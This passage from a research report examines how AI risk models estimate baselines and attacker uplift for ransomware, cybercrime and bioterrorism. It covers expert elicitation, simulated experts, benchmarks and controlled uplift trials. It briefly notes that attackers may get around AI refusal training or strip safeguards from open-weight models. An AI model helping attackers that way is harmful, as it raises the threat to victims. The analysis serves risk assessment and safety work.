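Even the number of successful attacks a gang makes each year is unclear. LockBit's 190 affiliates had about 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three per affiliate per year. Barrett and colleagues treat three or four successes a year as the rate for one person and multiply by ten for a gang. US cases against two individual affiliates, with at least 12 attacks each over two or three years, support treating the rate as one person's. But if many of the affiliates were themselves gangs, a gang's yearly total is closer to 3 than to 35. The final baseline implies about 13 a year.

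Much of the rest comes from security companies, which see only some of the victims and have products to sell. They also ask different questions in their surveys. Sophos asked firms about their most significant ransomware attack, which probably pushes the costs up. In one Sophos survey, 56% of victims paid and got their data back, whereas Chainalysis and Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases, find that about 30% pay. Barrett and colleagues used the lower figure. To estimate the mean payment, they took a Sophos average of $106,000, assumed it was a median, and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier Sophos report. If the $106,000 was already a mean, the ransom part of the estimated harm falls from $165,000 to about $32,000.

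The figures also change quickly. Across firms of all sizes, Sophos found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million between its 2024 and 2025 reports. The mean had risen 2.6-fold the year before. For firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, recovery cost $1.5 million in the 2024 report, more than twice the 2025 figure that the modellers used. If they had built the same model a year earlier, the baseline would have been about $210 million instead of $102 million, with no change in what AI does. Changes of that size would hide any effect of AI on yearly losses unless the effect was very large.

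### What cybercrime costs the world

Lukosiute and colleagues instead estimated the total cost of all cybercrime. They include online fraud as well as attacks on computers, because criminals often steal personal data to defraud the people it belongs to. They count money that goes to criminals, the cost of responding to an attack, and spending on defence. They leave out lost business, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and deaths, which are much harder to measure.

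The researchers reviewed 27 estimates. Only seven came directly from the original sources. They worked out the other 20 themselves from surveys, crime reports, cryptocurrency flows and even the earnings that victims of human trafficking reported from scam centres. Their own total combines three sources:

| Component | Source | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct losses of individuals | US academic survey of victims, scaled to the world | About $200 billion |
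| Direct and response costs of businesses | UK government survey of businesses, scaled to the world | About $200 billion |
| Further spending on defence | Global figures for cybersecurity spending | About $100 billion |
| Total | | About $500 billion |

Their 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion, but in the report's outline they give a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion.

They relied on victim surveys because most victims never contact the authorities. The head of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center said complaints in 2016 represented only 10% to 12% of US victims, and British and European estimates are similar. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2024* (2025) describes cybercrime as "significantly under-reported", even though more victims had sought help.

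Estimates of worldwide losses depend heavily on the reporting rate. Americans and others reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024. If they reported a tenth of all losses, and losses elsewhere are proportional to GDP, the world total is $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, or about $630 billion. If they reported 90%, it is about $70 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues consider 90% extreme, but they also suspect that people with large losses report more often, in which case multiplying by ten would overstate the total.

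Surveys also measure losses imperfectly, because victims interpret "cost" in different ways and some later get their money back. A few enormous losses can make up much of the total, so a sample's average depends heavily on whether it includes those victims. Scaling up from two rich countries to the world requires another guess. In research published by the UK government, the consultancy KPMG estimated that significant cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, or almost £195,000 per attack. World output is roughly 30 times Britain's, so the same scaling by GDP would give well over $500 billion for businesses alone, compared with GovAI's estimate of $200 billion. KPMG may count different costs, but scaling two British sources by the same simple rule can produce totals that differ by a factor of nearly three.

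Both are far below the totals that circulate in the press. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, cites a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025 from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, about 21 times GovAI's central figure. Part of the gap arises because the largest totals tend to include lost business and other indirect costs. But Lukosiute and colleagues list the security company eSentire's figure of $9.5 trillion for 2024 among the estimates with no published method, and warn that vendors gain publicity from large numbers. Economic models can also produce totals in the trillions. The results of a 2018 RAND study ranged from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Such models often extrapolate from databases of publicised incidents, which are more severe than typical incidents.

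The choice of baseline matters a great deal when a developer sets its threshold in dollars. The LessWrong post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* points out that if cybercrime does cost trillions, any software that makes attackers 1% more productive adds over $10 billion of damage a year. With GovAI's estimate of $500 billion, AI would have to increase cybercrime by 20% to add $100 billion, by 2% to add $10 billion and by 0.2% to add $1 billion. Across the 90% range, adding $100 billion would take an increase of between 10% and 100%. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect such an increase directly in the totals, even afterwards.

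The two baselines in this section aren't directly comparable either, because the recovery costs in the ransomware model include downtime and lost opportunities, which GovAI's total excludes. Dividing $102 million by $500 billion would therefore not give the ransomware scenario's share of world cybercrime costs.

### Turning an empty record into a rate

The largest disasters have no past cases, so dividing events by years gives a baseline of zero, and multiplying that by any uplift factor still gives zero. For example, according to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, the blackout in its power-grid study would cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid so far. Halstead and Righetti, by contrast, could compare their scenarios with two destructive worms, WannaCry and NotPetya.

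Statisticians have two common ways to estimate the chance of an event that hasn't been observed. Suppose an event hasn't happened in 50 years, and that it has the same unknown chance p of happening each year, independently of other years.

If an event has not occurred in 50 years, the "rule of three" gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its annual probability, p. The rule divides 3 by the number of years, here 3/50, or 6%. The exact bound is 5.8%, because the chance of 50 years without the event, (1 − p)⁵⁰, is 5% at that value and smaller for any higher p. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be much lower.

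A modeller can get a single estimate with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a spread of plausible values, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for modellers who want to assume little. For a yearly chance, it has the same effect as adding half a year with the event and half a year without it to the record. After 50 years without the event, the average estimate is 0.5/51, or about 1% a year.

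This 1% depends on the prior as well as the data. A prior that treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives 1/52, or about 1.9%. With thousands of observations the two estimates would nearly agree, but with no events on record the choice of prior doubles the answer. If a modeller thinks that only the last 25 years resemble the present, the shorter record raises the Jeffreys estimate to 1.9%, and the rule of three gives 12%.

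Fifty years without a $100 billion catastrophe are consistent with a baseline probability of either 1% or 6% a year. If AI doubled that probability, it would add $1 billion to the expected annual loss at the 1% baseline and $6 billion at the 6% baseline.

### Choosing what to count

A modeller also has to choose a reference class, the set of past events that count as the same kind of thing. The history of biological attacks illustrates this choice. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) mentions two cases that shaped the rules on biological security: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Aum tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s but is not known to have killed anyone with either. It later killed people with nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. In a third well-known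 case, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella in 1984, making about 750 people ill but killing nobody.

Counting only these three cases over the 50 years from 1976 to 2025 gives:

| What the modeller counts | Cases | Jeffreys estimate per year | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of these attacks, harmful or not | 3 | 6.9% | 15% |
| Attacks that killed someone | 1 | 2.9% | 9% |
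| Attacks that started an epidemic | 0 | 1.0% | 6% |

The estimates differ by a factor of seven, although every row is based on the same history. Including small criminal poisonings or counting each of Aum's attempts separately would raise the estimate in the first row further.

No cases fall in the narrowest class, which fits the feared event best. The widest class has some, but they are poor guides to an engineered epidemic, because putting salmonella on a salad bar required little skill and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. To estimate the risk of an epidemic from the first row, a modeller would need to know what share of such attacks would use a contagious agent and succeed, and the record contains no example of one that did. Data on failed or abandoned attempts would help, but those attempts are the most likely to remain secret.

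All of these calculations assume that the chance is the same every year. Someone with basic training can now do laboratory work that few experts could do in 1976, so the early decades of the record may be of little use for estimating the present chance. For reasons like this, the models of AI-enabled bioterrorism mostly base their baselines on quantities such as the number of people with the right training rather than on counts of past epidemics.

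### A baseline that moves

Barrett and colleagues' baseline allows attackers to have AI if that AI is too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark tasks. In support, they say most of their statistics cover roughly the last two to three years, before attackers widely adopted AI. They add that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5% of the tasks in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, in February 2025.

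This only partly fits the modellers' definition. GPT-4o could already solve five of Cybench's 40 tasks. Appendix E uses surveys and ransom data from 2025, and the modellers elsewhere describe cases from that year in which AI gave attackers meaningful help. The error in this baseline is probably small, at least compared with swings in ransom payments, which can halve or double within a year. It will be larger for anyone who repeats the exercise with newer crime data.

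Suppose losses would be $80 million a year without AI, but attackers' current use of AI has raised them to $100 million. If an expert estimates that a strong AI doubles the risk compared with no AI, the correct estimate of losses with that AI is $160 million. A modeller who uses $100 million as the figure for a world without AI gets $200 million instead, which counts the effect of current AI use twice.

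OpenAI avoids part of this problem by fixing its baseline at 2021, before ChatGPT. In its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its capability thresholds, it judges how much a model helps novices make biological and chemical weapons compared with the tools available that year. But each year it becomes harder to say what attackers would be doing with 2021 tools.

Peppin and colleagues describe marginal risk as the increase in risk over existing tools, such as the internet. This comparison can change a study's conclusion. In a 2023 experiment, small groups of students used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that such systems would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. They hadn't tested what the students could have found online without a chatbot. When a RAND team made that comparison with 45 participants, the plans from groups with a chatbot did not score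 significantly higher than those from groups with only the internet. Both studies used AI systems that are long out of date, but studies of newer systems still need a comparison group.

If "existing tools" includes last year's AI, however, the baseline rises with every release. Ten successive models could each raise the risk by 10% over the previous one, and each increase might look acceptable on its own, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

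The baseline would also move without AI. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes how criminals who sell hacking as a service have opened cybercrime to people with little technical skill, and how attacks that shut down services such as hospitals have become common. Police operations have the opposite effect. Average payments to LockBit affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024, the year police disrupted the group, to about $5,000 in 2025. A modeller comparing losses before and after an AI release would have to separate the release's effect from these changes.

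Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest looking for AI's influence more directly, for example by tracking AI-generated code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. This evidence could show how widely attackers use AI, but measuring uplift would still require an estimate of what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

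## How the models represent AI's help to attackers

Once modellers have a baseline, they must decide which of its numbers AI would change and by how much. A chatbot that writes good phishing emails might persuade more recipients to click, let one criminal write to ten times as many people, or encourage a newcomer to try, and each effect would change a different risk factor.

### The forms of uplift

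Barrett and colleagues distinguish three forms. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

Volume uplift is a rise in the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

In the worked example that introduced the basic formula, the volume uplift is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. Target uplift means that the same attackers can attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so Barrett and colleagues look at how the numbers of attackers and successful attacks change in each of their paired scenarios.

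Models of biological attacks often have to represent AI's help differently, as a rise in the share of people who can complete a task. Righetti's question about science graduates and influenza is an example. If 0.1% of a million trained people could make a virus and AI raised that share to 0.2%, another thousand people could do it. Hardly any of them would want to, so the modeller still has to estimate how many would try.

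The basic formula has no term for savings of time or money, so modellers have to convert them into changes in its other terms. In the ransomware baseline, an attempt takes about five person-days. If AI halved that, a gang could make twice as many attempts. It could also make the same number with half the people, which would make crime more profitable and might attract new gangs, or spend the spare days looking for richer victims, which would raise the harm per success. Specialists whom Barrett and colleagues consulted disagreed about what gangs would do. AI could take over slow technical work such as finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them, but a gang that attacks far more often is more likely to attract attention.

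The form matters most when the baseline is very low. Adding ten percentage points to a 0.1% chance of success multiplies it by 101, to 10.1%, while adding ten points to a 20% chance multiplies it by 1.5, to 30%. The expected loss rises by the same factor.

Suppose an experiment finds that AI raises people's success rate from 20% to 30%. At least three rules fit this result, and they give very different predictions for people who start somewhere else:

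| Rule | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds 10 percentage points | 10.1% | 30% | 90% |
| AI multiplies success by 1.5 | 0.15% | 30% | 120%, which is impossible |
| AI prevents one failure in eight | 12.6% | 30% | 82.5% |

Anyone who applies a result from students to hobbyists or state hackers has chosen a rule of this kind, perhaps without noticing. A developer that sets a limit on uplift, as Anthropic has, also needs to specify the starting point.

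### A first attempt with five puzzles

SaferAI's March 2025 pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one step of one attack. In the attack, a gang uses targeted phishing to get into a very large US company and then installs malware. Specialists estimated only the chance that the gang develops and deploys working malware, assuming that the phishing has succeeded. In a separate study, professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI.

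The risk indicator was Cybench, a set of "capture the flag" exercises in which the solver must break into or take apart a piece of software to find a hidden string of text. Each task has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed. The researchers chose five tasks with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they asked the experts how likely the gang would be to succeed if this was the hardest task its AI could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per task to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

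On average, they thought that AI systems of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. An AI that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. At the top of that range, the expected loss would be 2.6 times the baseline even if AI helped with nothing else.

These estimates come from very few people. Of twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. For the fourth task, which took the fastest human team about four hours, the published table contains final estimates from five people. Three of them had discussed the tasks in one group and chose 55% or 60%. The other two, in a separate group, both chose 33%. The average is 48%, at least 7 percentage points away from every individual estimate.

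The two groups disagreed about whether the puzzles resemble real attacks. The group with the higher estimates argued that many gangs have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. The other group argued that each puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas developing real malware involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use an AI effectively for such work. Because the members of each group had talked to one another, the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

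Murray, Papadatos and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of this kind would not resolve the disagreement. They recommended tests that more closely resemble the attack steps, including experiments that compare people with and without AI. They also reported two problems with the procedure. Because the tasks came in order of difficulty, some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task. A long first solve time can mean that a task is tedious rather than hard.

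### Fifty estimates for one attack

In the December 2025 study, Barrett and colleagues extended the method to a whole attack, the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between the two, and their reasons. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion of the results, and the experts gave a second set of estimates. The process takes weeks or months of part-time work, and the researchers did it for only one of their nine scenarios.

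They examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI did the marking. They kept Cybench and BountyBench and linked each risk factor to one of the two:

| Risk factor | Benchmark | How well it fits, according to Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access, execution, privilege escalation | BountyBench | Tasks involve exploiting real software in a realistic setting |
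| Number of gangs, attempts per gang | BountyBench | Indirect: they expect both to depend on the early attack steps |
| Lateral movement | Cybench | Neither benchmark is ideal; a few Cybench tasks involve several servers |
| Encrypting the victim's files | Cybench | Several tasks involve cryptography |
| Getting the victim to pay | Cybench | Neither is ideal |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | Better encryption makes recovery more expensive |
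| Size of the ransom | Cybench | Probably not closely related to either |

The benchmark is a reasonable guide to how much AI helps with breaking into software, but a poor one for most other parts of an attack. An expert asked how much more a victim would pay if the gang's AI could solve a certain cryptography puzzle has to guess what else such an AI could do. The experts discussed this problem and thought that the abilities of earlier AI systems tended to rise together, so a system that was good at coding was also good at negotiating. In their view, newer training methods have weakened this link, and an AI can now be excellent at technical work without writing much better than its predecessors. The same benchmark score may therefore mean less help with extortion than it once did.

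Converting a real AI's results into one of the five levels is also hard because BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty. The researchers had an AI rank its 47 tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a specialist to check part of the result. The best system they knew of, an OpenAI coding agent, had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding rank 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

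It had solved only two of those 14. The experts, however, had to assume that an AI at a given level could solve that level's task and every easier one. This made the current AI look more reliable on easy tasks and less capable on hard ones than it was. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that the BountyBench results did not include newer models, so they probably underestimated the AI of the time. The scale also ends at the hardest task, so an AI that can do far more than solve the benchmark gets the same estimates as one that barely solves it.

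Between the two rounds, the experts discussed the reasons for their estimates. For the number of gangs, some said the main obstacle to becoming a ransomware affiliate is getting a criminal group to accept you. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI can't do much about that. Others thought newcomers could work alone with publicly available old ransomware code. The reply was that victims are more likely to pay a gang whose name they know. For initial access, the experts expected an AI that could solve only the easiest tasks to make almost no difference. The later tasks involve exploiting the kind of flaw that lets an intruder in, so an AI that could solve them might bring the chance of success close to 100%.

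The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. Part of the difference arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit. There were also signs that some experts answered carelessly or found the questions confusing. One gave a value a third as large as the baseline, and another gave the same number for all five tasks.

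The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some of the ranges in the Monte Carlo simulation are therefore probably much too narrow or too wide.

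### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Barrett and colleagues replaced the human experts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five professional roles, such as malware analyst and defender of company networks, and asked for an estimate in each role. They tested the method on the ransomware scenario, where they had the nine human experts' estimates for comparison.

The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated quantities did not match the human estimates and were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

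The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks. The humans and the AI started from the same baselines, which were already between 50% and 80% for five of the six probabilities. The sixth, the chance that the victim pays, started at about 30%. If the baseline is 70% and AI can only help, every answer has to lie between 70% and 100%, so even two people who disagree completely about AI can differ by at most 30 percentage points. The quantities had no such ceiling, and the humans and the AI differed widely on them.

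These gaps multiply in the total. If the simulated experts' estimates are 70% lower for both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang, and match the human estimates on everything else, their total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the human total.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk. That would follow if the human estimates were right, but nobody has checked either set against real attacks, and the nine humans' estimates could just as well be too high. The average of the human distribution lies above the middle half of its values, so a minority of very high values strongly affects it.

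The simulated estimates had other weaknesses. The AI sometimes predicted less uplift from solving a harder task than from solving an easier one, although its instructions said that an AI that could solve the harder task could also solve all the easier ones. The five roles also agreed with each other more than the humans did, which may only mean that one AI model playing five roles has less variety of opinion than several people. A cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated values for implausible ones, but an estimate that is three times too low may still look plausible.

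### Testing people with and without AI

Experiments can avoid some of this guesswork by giving people the same task with and without AI. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that AI models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but that these tests don't measure hands-on laboratory skill. The tests also don't show whether a novice can get expert-level help from a chatbot and use it over a long, complicated task.

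Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in two groups of about equal size, which they describe as the largest public trial of its kind. They registered their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. The main outcome was completing a sequence of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the novices with AI did (about four people), compared with 6.6% of those without it (about five). On a typical individual task, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

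The result is evidence against the idea that chatbots of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence against smaller effects. By a rough calculation, if AI had really raised success on the main outcome from 6.6% to 16.6%, a trial of this size would have missed the difference about half the time. A rise of that size would multiply the number of people capable of a rare attack by 2.5.

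The uncertainty also grows when a modeller combines several tasks in sequence. If an attack required three tasks and the same ratio applied to each, the ratio for the whole attack would rise from 1.4 to 2.7, and the interval would widen to about 0.4 to 18. A risk model could use the trial's figures as an input, but the total would be very uncertain.

Researchers also need to decide how large a difference should count as uplift. In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights proposed a rule for this. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) applied it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They recruited 527 people with little or no relevant education to play an attacker and write a plan. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which ones AI had contributed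 to.

The participants formed three groups. One wrote a plan using only a search engine, then revised it with AI on a second day. Another used only a search engine and stopped after the first day. The third had AI from the start. This allows two comparisons. "Generative uplift" is the difference between plans written with AI and plans written without it. "Revisionist uplift" is the improvement when people use AI to revise an existing plan.

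The specialists rated each part of a plan on several scales, such as accuracy and likelihood of success. For Gupta and colleagues to call the uplift material, at least one of these ratings has to pass two tests in both comparisons:

- **The difference is unlikely to be chance.** For generative uplift, they use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which puts all the plans in order of their scores and checks whether those written with AI tend to rank higher. For revisionist uplift, they use the signed-rank test, which ranks each person's changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. The limit is a 5% chance of a false alarm, which they tighten because they test many ratings at once. With 20 ratings, for example, each would have to meet a limit of 0.25%.
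- **The difference is large enough.** The average has to rise by at least 10% of the scale's full range.

Only the radiological plans passed. In all four fields, however, specialists judged some of the AI's instruction to be at least as good as an expert teacher's, from 19% of the sampled conversations in biology to 69% in chemistry. An AI can therefore teach at an expert's level without making the resulting plans much better than a search engine would. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model more widely, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the test.

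The rule for size is again a problem when baselines are low. On a scale from 0% to 100%, an increase must be at least ten percentage points, or 10% of the range, to count. If AI raised the estimated chance of success from 1% to 9%, the attack would be nine times as likely to succeed, but the increase would be too small to count. A rise from 60% to 70% would count, although the attack would be only 1.17 times as likely to succeed. For mass-casualty attacks, where the baseline chance is usually low, a modeller would need the ratio as well.

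The revisionist comparison is also flawed because nobody revised a plan without AI on the second day, so part of any improvement may come from having more time to think. Requiring uplift in both comparisons guards against this, but it could miss an AI that helps people start a plan and does little to improve an existing one. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Nobody carried out the plans, so even the likelihood of success is a specialist's opinion.

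Barrett and colleagues agree that experiments, where they are possible, would be better evidence than benchmark scores. But researchers can't run a controlled trial with a state's hacking unit, and they can only test AI that already exists. Elicitation lets them ask about future AI. GovAI's surveys do this by describing the future capability in words instead of using a benchmark.

### Does every attacker get the AI?

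SaferAI's modellers assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers may find ways around this training or remove the safeguards from a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Barrett and colleagues say that even the most advanced models are still vulnerable to such methods, and that a later version of the risk model could include the probability that an attacker gets access.

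A modeller should apply the probability of access to the marginal risk rather than the total, because gangs that can't use the AI still attack as they did before. At the highest figure from the pilot, AI raises the chance of success from 25% to 65%. If 40% of gangs get access, the average chance of success is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 25% = 41%. Multiplying 65% by 0.4 would give 26%, as if AI had almost no effect, and with 20% access the result would be 13%, well below the 25% baseline.

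Even the 41% estimate depends on the assumption that the gangs with access are typical. Those that can get around an AI's safeguards may be the most skilled ones, which need its help least. But one skilled criminal could sell a working method to many others, which might give the gangs with the most to gain access too.

Attackers with access to AI may also use it poorly. Barrett and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk added when all the attackers in a scenario make full use of AI, so their estimates are closer to what AI could add than to what it adds today. Their Bayesian network can already represent mixed use, such as a third of gangs using the best available AI and the rest using a weaker one, but choosing those proportions would require evidence about which AI systems criminals use.

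## What SaferAI's nine cyber models found

Barrett and colleagues estimate that the best AI of October 2025 would raise the expected annual loss in seven of their nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The estimated loss falls in the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by states. Nearly all the results come from the simulated experts, since human experts made estimates only for ransomware against smaller firms. Barrett and colleagues call the results illustrative and warn against using them directly for decisions without further validation. They think the results can still help with relative judgements, such as which defences to improve first.

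### From estimates to a total

Barrett and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range for each factor. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which lies between 0% and 100% and can lean towards either end. For quantities, such as the number of gangs, they use a PERT distribution, which stretches a beta distribution between a minimum a and a maximum b. If m is the most likely value, the average is:

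average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

The expert's best guess supplies m, and a computer searches for the a and b that best match the expert's range.

This step matters because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which can be far from the average. If an expert thinks 10 gangs is most likely and the fitted limits are 1 and 61, the average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 61) ÷ 6 = 17 gangs.

The Monte Carlo simulation then picks an expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the draws. For the ransomware figures in their appendix, Barrett and colleagues repeated this 100,000 times and pooled the results. Every expert has equal weight, so one very high estimate can raise the average considerably. If eight experts expected a loss of $200 million and a ninth expected $5 billion, the pooled average would be about $733 million.

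The spread of the pooled results describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss. Because it leaves out how much losses vary from year to year, readers cannot use it to calculate the chance that next year's losses will exceed a given sum.

### Two levels of AI

Barrett and colleagues report results for two levels of AI. "October 2025 AI" combines the best scores they knew of on two benchmarks, which were 55% on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by OpenAI's Codex agent running o3. "Saturating AI" can solve the hardest tasks the experts considered on both benchmarks.

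SaferAI placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Cybench scale using its 55% score on the 37 tasks Anthropic had run, or about 20 tasks. It assumed the model could solve the 20 tasks with the shortest first solve times, the hardest of which took the fastest human team 45 minutes. The simulated experts had made estimates for a 43-minute task, which was close enough. The human experts had considered only five tasks, and the hardest one within the model's reach took 11 minutes. For the factors linked to Cybench, the human experts' figures for October 2025 AI therefore describe a weaker system than the simulated experts' figures do.

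On BountyBench the error may be in the opposite direction. Barrett and colleagues credited the Codex agent with the 14 easiest tasks. For the human estimates they used a task involving a flaw in LibreChat, a chat program. They rank this task 13th in the text of their appendix but 16th in its table. If 16th is right, they should have used the third-easiest task under their own rule, and the human estimates of uplift from October 2025 AI are probably too high.

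The choice of task type matters too. BountyBench's three types are finding an unknown flaw (Detect), attacking a known one (Exploit) and repairing one (Patch). Barrett and colleagues used Detect because it is the hardest and, in their view, the most relevant. But the ransomware gangs in their scenario break in through known flaws that victims have not yet patched, which resembles Exploit. In the benchmark's paper, *BountyBench* (2025), the Codex agent scored 12.5% on Detect and 47.5% on Exploit, and an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.5% on Exploit. A modeller who linked initial access to Exploit would have placed the AI of 2025 much higher on the scale.

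### Ransomware against smaller firms, in dollars

Barrett and colleagues present the multipliers for the nine scenarios in a bar chart and print the underlying AI estimates for one, ransomware against smaller firms. These are the simulated experts' most likely values for the ten factors they re-estimated:

| Factor | Baseline | October 2025 AI | Saturating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
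| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encryption | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

No single change is dramatic, but together they raise the estimated yearly loss from $104 million to about $246 million with October 2025 AI (2.4 times as much) and $555 million with saturating AI (5.3 times as much). These are rough estimates, made by multiplying the most likely values and holding the four other attack steps at their baseline. Barrett and colleagues got $102 million for the baseline loss because they rounded the harm down.

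The simulation itself produces lower and much less certain totals:

| Level | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturating AI | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million estimate for October 2025 AI is not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their closeness does not show that the AI makes no difference. The baseline is a product of most likely values, whereas $103 million is the most likely value of a simulated product. The latter can be far lower when the curves are lopsided, because a low draw at any of nine steps is enough to pull the whole product down. For October 2025 AI, the most likely chance of a successful attack in the simulation is 1.6%, while multiplying the most likely values of the steps gives over 10%.

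Barrett and colleagues divide the average loss with AI by the average baseline loss, which avoids this problem. The human experts became less certain as the AI became more capable, and their extreme values moved further out. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. Their range spans a factor of about 200 for October 2025 AI and a factor of 96 for saturating AI, which nobody had yet seen.

### Results across the nine scenarios

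With October 2025 AI, the models give these results relative to the baseline:

| Scenario | Chance of success | Expected annual loss | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phishing | Up | Up, by the most of any scenario | One of the two largest rises in the number of attacks |
| 2. Data breach | No improvement | Up | The other of the two largest rises in attacks |
| 3. Initial access broker | Up | Up | At least one factor falls |
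| 4. Denial of service | Up | Up | At least one factor falls |
| 5. Ransomware, smaller firm | Up | Up | More gangs |
| 6. Ransomware, large firm | Up | Down | Ransoms fall; few extra gangs |
| 7. Infrastructure, smaller | Up | Up | |
| 8. Infrastructure, larger | Up | Up | Little help yet with sophisticated exploits |
| 9. Espionage | No improvement | Down | All four main factors fall |

For phishing, the simulated experts pointed out that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. An amateur with $1,000 can do little of either without AI. Across the nine scenarios, though, Barrett and colleagues found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the uplift from AI.

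The data breach scenario shows why it helps to separate the factors. Its attackers log in with bought passwords, and their estimated chance of success is no higher with October 2025 AI, but the estimated loss rises because there are more attacks.

Losses are higher with saturating AI than with October 2025 AI, and the chance of success is higher in every scenario except espionage, where it is about the same. According to the simulated experts, current AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits in the larger infrastructure attack, but an AI able to solve all of BountyBench probably could. Their answers often described such narrow obstacles, which block an attacker almost completely until the AI is good enough to remove them.

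Barrett and colleagues also looked for target uplift by comparing the paired scenarios. They found no clear sign of it in ransomware, because AI added more gangs and more successful attacks against smaller firms than against large ones. The infrastructure results were mixed. The number of attackers grew faster for the larger utility, particularly between the two AI levels, but the number of successful attacks grew faster for the smaller one.

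### Why two estimates fell

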